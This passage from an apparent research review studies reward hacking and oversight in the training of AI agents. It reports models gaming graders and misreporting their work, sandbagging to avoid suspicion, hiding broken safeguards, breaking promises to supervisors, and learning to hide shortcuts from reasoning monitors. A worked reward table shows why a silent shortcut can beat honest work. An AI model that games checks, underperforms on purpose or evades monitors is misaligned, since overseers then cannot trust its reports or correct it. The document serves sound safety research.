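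Newer training methods reward agents' choices about memory. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes a shift from hand-written rules for managing memory to systems that learn to manage it through reinforcement learning. In *CompactionRL* (2026), an agent that is running out of context writes a summary, then continues from that and its last few turns. The final reward for the task trains how the agent writes summaries as well as how it does the task. Cursor trains its commercial coding model, Composer, in much the same way. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to agents that keep their memory in ordinary files.

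If an independent check of the finished work determines the reward, an agent gains nothing by falsely reporting success in its summary, and may lose reward because the false report makes it stop too early. But truthfully recording a shortcut can raise its reward. If an attempt succeeds because the agent wrote down where it had found the answers, training will reinforce that summary along with the search.

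There are very few documented cases of an agent gaming a reward by managing its own memory or retrieval. The closest is in *MEM1* (2025), which trained an agent to maintain its own memory while it searched for answers. Partway through training, the agent began to search less, perhaps to avoid formatting errors. Its reward rose because its output followed the required format more reliably, although its answers were based on too little information. With more training, it also learned to gather information, and its reward rose faster. The agent changed what it observed by searching less, but it was exploiting the reward's emphasis on format, not its memory.

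Other problems in training looked similar but had different causes:

- *MEMENTO* (2026), which trains an agent to take notes on long texts, reports frequent reward hacking in early experiments. The target was the language model that judged the answers. The developers now screen answers for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, and an answer that fails the screening earns no reward.
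- In *From Player to Master* (2026), a model wrote memories to help an agent in a series of games. When its reward covered all the later games, training often collapsed and the memories became generic. The paper blames randomness in the later games. Rewarding each memory by the next game alone was more stable.

A reward for the content of the memory itself might be easier to game. In *Look Back to Reason Forward*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward an agent when a memory update adds information from the correct answer. An agent might collect this reward by listing every plausible answer it finds. The memory's fixed length limits this, as does a separate reward that requires the final answer to match exactly.

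Most researchers in this area are trying to make memory useful and do not look for gaming, so the small number of cases is only weak evidence that gaming is rare.

### Telling agents not to trust their memory

The simplest remedy is to tell agents to use their memories only for reference and to decide independently based on the current situation. In Shao and colleagues' tests, this instruction lowered the average unsafe rate in the 40 cases from 71.8% to 51.4%. The rate was zero when agents had no memory.

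The same instruction had a similar effect on a coding agent whose memory held strategies from fixing software bugs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without memory, 54.4% with memory, and 66.9% with both memory and the instruction. In both tests, the instruction reversed less than half of the damage.

### Notes that keep their conditions

Agents that write overly broad notes could instead record the task, the occasion and who gave permission. Liang and colleagues propose training models to do this but did not test it. Their other results are mixed on whether it would work.

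Notes that the audit rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest ones. GPT-5.6 wrote narrower notes than the Claude models: only 15% of its notes about confirmation contained a standing rule, compared with 69% to 94% of theirs. But with notes from the repair sessions, GPT-5.6 hid broken safeguards 96% of the time, up from 36%.

Sonnet 4.6 wrote fewer standing rules when the memory file already contained a long description of the user's hobbies, and its unsafe rate fell from 80% to 53%. The rules it did write were as harmful as before. This suggests that wording matters for at least one model, although three other Claude models showed no comparable and consistent drop.

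Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a memory by what agents do with it as well as by how it reads, for example by running the same task with and without the memory, as they did. They also suggest that a harness could ask the user for confirmation before an agent acts irreversibly on a remembered preference. This safeguard would not depend on how well the agent had worded its notes.

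### Transcripts in place of notes

A transcript preserves conditions that a note may leave out. The table shows how often agents acted unsafely in coding scenarios where they should have checked with the user, and how often they hid a broken safeguard.

| Model | Unsafe: no memory | Unsafe: transcript | Unsafe: note | Hidden: no memory | Hidden: transcript | Hidden: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
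| Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 33% | 81% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% | 11% | 49% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 6% | 9% | 38% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 14% | 15% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Transcripts removed almost all of the effect on hidden safeguards for every model except Sonnet 4.6. The result for Fable 5 is less informative because its safety classifier ended 91% of the sessions with transcripts, and the researchers counted those as sessions in which nothing was hidden. Transcripts helped less with unsafe actions. When the task was to apply a batch of already reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful, transcripts did as much damage as notes for three of the five models.

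Zhao and colleagues' study of raw and condensed experience suggests that full records influence an agent more than condensed notes do. The researchers removed, scrambled or replaced what agents remembered in four memory systems. Interfering with the full records made agents do much worse on most tasks, but corrupting the notes or replacing them with meaningless symbols usually made little difference.

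Many of the notes that Zhao and colleagues examined were vague lessons about how to do a task, which an agent can ignore with little loss, while those in Liang and colleagues' experiments were mostly short, direct rules about what a user wanted or how to handle a failing test. The effect of transcripts also depends on what they record. They did little harm when they recorded legitimate repairs, but the Wordle agents also had a full record of their past games, and they almost always repeated a successful hack once that record included one. Keeping transcripts would therefore not protect an agent whose past work contains a rewarded shortcut.

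### An outside supervisor

Shi, Wang and colleagues tried to make models more resistant before they had any memory to misuse. They worked with two systems in which a model trains by inventing and solving tasks. Their method, *ANCHOR*, adds a second language model that reviews the tasks, plans, outputs and results, and points out problems without supplying solutions. A summary of its comments goes into the instructions for the next training step.

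After training, the researchers tested the models on the 41 memory cases. An eight-billion-parameter model did best, resisting the shortcut in 73.2% of cases, compared with 34.1% after ordinary training and 43.9% with a fixed set of safety instructions. Before any of this training, the model had resisted in 61.0% of cases, so much of the improvement reversed damage done by ordinary training. A three-billion-parameter coding model did not benefit, scoring 58.5% with or without the supervisor.

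The supervisor also had a strong hint about the test, because its rules listed unnecessary freebies as a sign of reward hacking and the prompt for summarising its comments gave unrequested compensation as an example. Even so, the eight-billion-parameter model improved least in customer service, where it resisted in four of ten cases, up from two.

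## Monitoring, penalties and permission during training

Developers who cannot secure every input to the reward can still change how they train the model. They can try to detect faked success, subtract reward for it, or tell the model that the shortcut is allowed so that learning to take it does less harm.

### Telling real success from faked success

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, studied cases where several measurements of one outcome can all be wrong. In their simplest dataset, each example is a short Python program about a vault that starts with a diamond inside. A protector and a robber act on the vault, and then three measurements check how shiny its contents are, how hard they are, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". In one example, the protector rewrites the shininess and description checks,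 and the robber then takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, so all three measurements indicate a diamond.

The detector learns from a trusted set of examples, where the designers know that the measurements are right, and an untrusted set, where some are wrong and nobody knows which. This resembles training an agent first on actions that people understand and then letting reinforcement learning find actions that they don't. In the untrusted vault programs, 40% are real successes and 10% are fakes, so a fifth of the apparent successes are false.

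One method uses examples where tampering may have only partly worked. If one measurement indicates a diamond and another does not, something may have interfered. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these inconsistent examples from trusted ones, then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. This worked best on a set of stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor, but it did much worse than a detector trained on the true answers. On the most realistic dataset, where the task was to tell whether a function that passed its tests was correct, none of the new methods beat the simple baselines.

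The researchers themselves wrote the tampering into the data instead of training an agent to do it. An agent that tampered only when it could fake every measurement would leave no inconsistent examples for the probe to learn from.

Later detectors have used the internal activity of large models during real training. Højmark and colleagues describe results from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. Probes on Claude Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easy to hack from harder ones, and this difference grew over training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

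A model can think about its grader and still do honest work, so awareness of a grader is not tampering. Testing a tampering detector properly requires models that have learned to tamper, and these can be hard to produce. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Reinforcement learning produced less hacking than the developers expected, perhaps because Qwen 3 models that learn to hack one problem tend not to hack others.

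### Reading the model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can read the reasoning as well as the result. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues published examples of such reasoning from OpenAI models in training. In one that Rogero reproduces, a model planned to make a verification function always return true.

A model's reasoning can also reveal cheating that isn't visible in its score. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

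Baker and colleagues found that lowering the reward whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat can teach a model to hide its intentions and keep cheating. The penalty makes the reward depend on the monitor's verdict, which in turn depends on text the model writes.

In a made-up example, honest work earns an average reward of 0.4, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty for being flagged is 0.8. The agent earns the most by taking the shortcut and hiding it from the monitor.

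| What the model does | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0% | 0.40 |
| Takes a shortcut and discusses it | 90% | 0.28 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 10% | 0.92 |

Without the penalty, both kinds of shortcut earn 1, so the model gains nothing by hiding. With the penalty, honest work earns more than the open shortcut, but the silent shortcut earns more than either. A penalty above 6 would make honest work the best choice in this example. But if the monitor also flagged 10% of honest attempts by mistake, no penalty would be large enough, because honest work and silent shortcuts would lose the same amount on average.

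Removing flagged attempts from the training data creates similar pressure, since the shortcuts that remain are mostly ones the agent doesn't mention in its reasoning. The problem also extends beyond written reasoning. In REALab, the agent that trained against a tampering detector learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

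In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, the model discussed hacking about as much at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the change.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. A careful reader could therefore still have caught most hacks, but someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

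Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Without that penalty, the model has one less reason to hide its plans, but other factors may still make its reasoning less informative. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because there was no benchmark for it yet. The blog post *anthropic has some alignment problems* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI uses a technique called recurrent depth, which can make written reasoning less faithful and harder to monitor. According to the report, this had not been a problem in practice with OpenAI's Astra model.

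### Permission to take the shortcut

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that learning to hack rewards can make a model behave worse in general (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). An open replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, uses coding environments that allow the same hacks, such as exiting the program before the tests check its answer.

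Models that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitors and sabotage safety research. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from ordinary chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

The remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable, and to leave this statement out afterwards. It reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using it to train Claude. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) includes a strongly worded prompt of this kind, which asks the model to hack at every opportunity because "this will help us understand our environments better".

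A model that hacks successfully is rewarded for going against its developers' wishes, unless it was given permission, in which case it is rewarded for following instructions. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that models learn from their earlier training on text to associate hacking with being misaligned, and that giving permission in the prompt breaks this association. Rogero says the reasons the prompt works are poorly understood.

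Inoculation does not fix the reward, so the model still learns to hack in training and its score still overstates how well it does the task. The inoculating wording may also have to be in the training prompt. The main finding of *Shallow Beliefs* is that fine-tuning on synthetic documents "does not inoculate" a model against the wider misbehaviour.

### When the old prompt comes back

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that inoculated models can behave well under ordinary prompts but badly under prompts that resemble the training prompt.

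In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. A model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler in 31% of its answers to a question about its name. The researchers then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt at test time, seven of the ten identified as Hitler in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers restored the prompt, the models did so almost every time. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With a second inoculation prompt, the persona returned only when the test prompt had very similar wording.

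These models learned from fixed examples, whereas Anthropic's models learned by reinforcement from their own attempts and wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested each difference separately. The models in these tests had learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions, and the table shows how often they gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions when given the training prompt again.

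| Model | Training examples | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Written by another model | 21.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Written by GPT-4.1 itself | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, no reasoning | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, reasoning removed | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Written by another model, reasoning included | 3.1% |

Reasoning seems to help, but part of the improvement still appeared when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only its empty tags. They did not test reinforcement learning, so the size of the gap in a model like Claude is uncertain. They expect inoculation to work better for reward hacking than for a Nazi persona, because a model is less likely to associate hacking with being evil.

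Later studies found gaps of different sizes. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated the trivia experiment with Qwen3-32B and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721, in line with the low rate Dubiński and colleagues reported for that model under harmless prompts. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up token in the training prompts. Every test prompt containing the token increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the original statement often did too.

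It may be possible to predict which prompts will bring back the suppressed behaviour. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared the model's internal activity under different prompts. The more this activity resembled the activity under the training prompt, the more strongly the behaviour came back. Comparing the wording of the prompts predicted this less accurately. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, which trains the inoculated model to answer the same way with the training prompt as without it.

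### Whether training teaches models to follow the grader

Penalties and permission would both be less reliable with a model that had learned to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Such a model would look well behaved as long as the grader rewarded good behaviour. Højmark and colleagues, whose results on o3 were discussed earlier, designed a way to distinguish such a model from one that behaves well regardless of what the grader rewards.

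Researchers fine-tune two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If each copy writes code in the style its grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

The conflict is necessary because a model that aims only to please users might assume that they like whatever the grader rewards. Stating the preferences in a prompt would not work well, since models sometimes recognise this as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote the code that users preferred.

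The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 from a training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions followed the grader more when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their behavior changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader.

Another test was about honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

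| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training on the documents made the late version mostly honest when it believed that honesty earned reward. The documents did not teach it to lie, because it was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it trained on any of them.

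Models that had learned to hack tests also followed the grader's preferences more than the original models did. On one coding style, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to hack shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned the hacks, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than the specific hacks.

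The evidence of an increase during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short programming tasks. The method also depends on the model acting on its new beliefs. Models often failed to recall them in more complicated environments, so a small shift could mean either that the model doesn't follow the grader or that the documents had little effect. *Shallow Beliefs* gives another reason for caution about beliefs instilled this way.

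A measurement like this can show that a tendency has grown but not which part of training caused it. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common.

### Choosing among the defences

| Defence | What it requires | What it leaves in place | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting faked measurements | Examples known to be genuine, and for some methods, failed tampering | The incentive to tamper, unless detection affects the reward | Misses fakes that look like real success |
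| Reading the reasoning without using it in the reward | Reasoning that reflects what the model does | The incentive to take shortcuts | Misses silent shortcuts |
| Penalising the reasoning | A monitor accurate enough to judge it | Shortcuts the monitor does not catch | Teaches the model to stop mentioning them |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that covers the shortcut | The shortcut and the inflated score | Misbehaviour returns under similar prompts |

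A monitor helps most when developers use it to find and fix flaws in an environment, for example by locking the evaluator. The model then can't take the shortcut, whether or not it would have mentioned the shortcut. Inoculation is more useful for flaws that developers have not found, because a general statement that hacking is allowed does not have to name each flaw.

Developers can combine monitoring with permission to hack, but the permission changes what the monitor should look for. A model told to hack may describe its hacks openly, which makes them easier to find, but an open description no longer shows that the model would disobey instructions. To learn whether it would, developers have to test it without the permission and with prompts that resemble the permission. Decoupled approval and MONA avoid some of these difficulties by reducing what the agent gains from tampering, but they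 need an overseer who can judge actions in advance.
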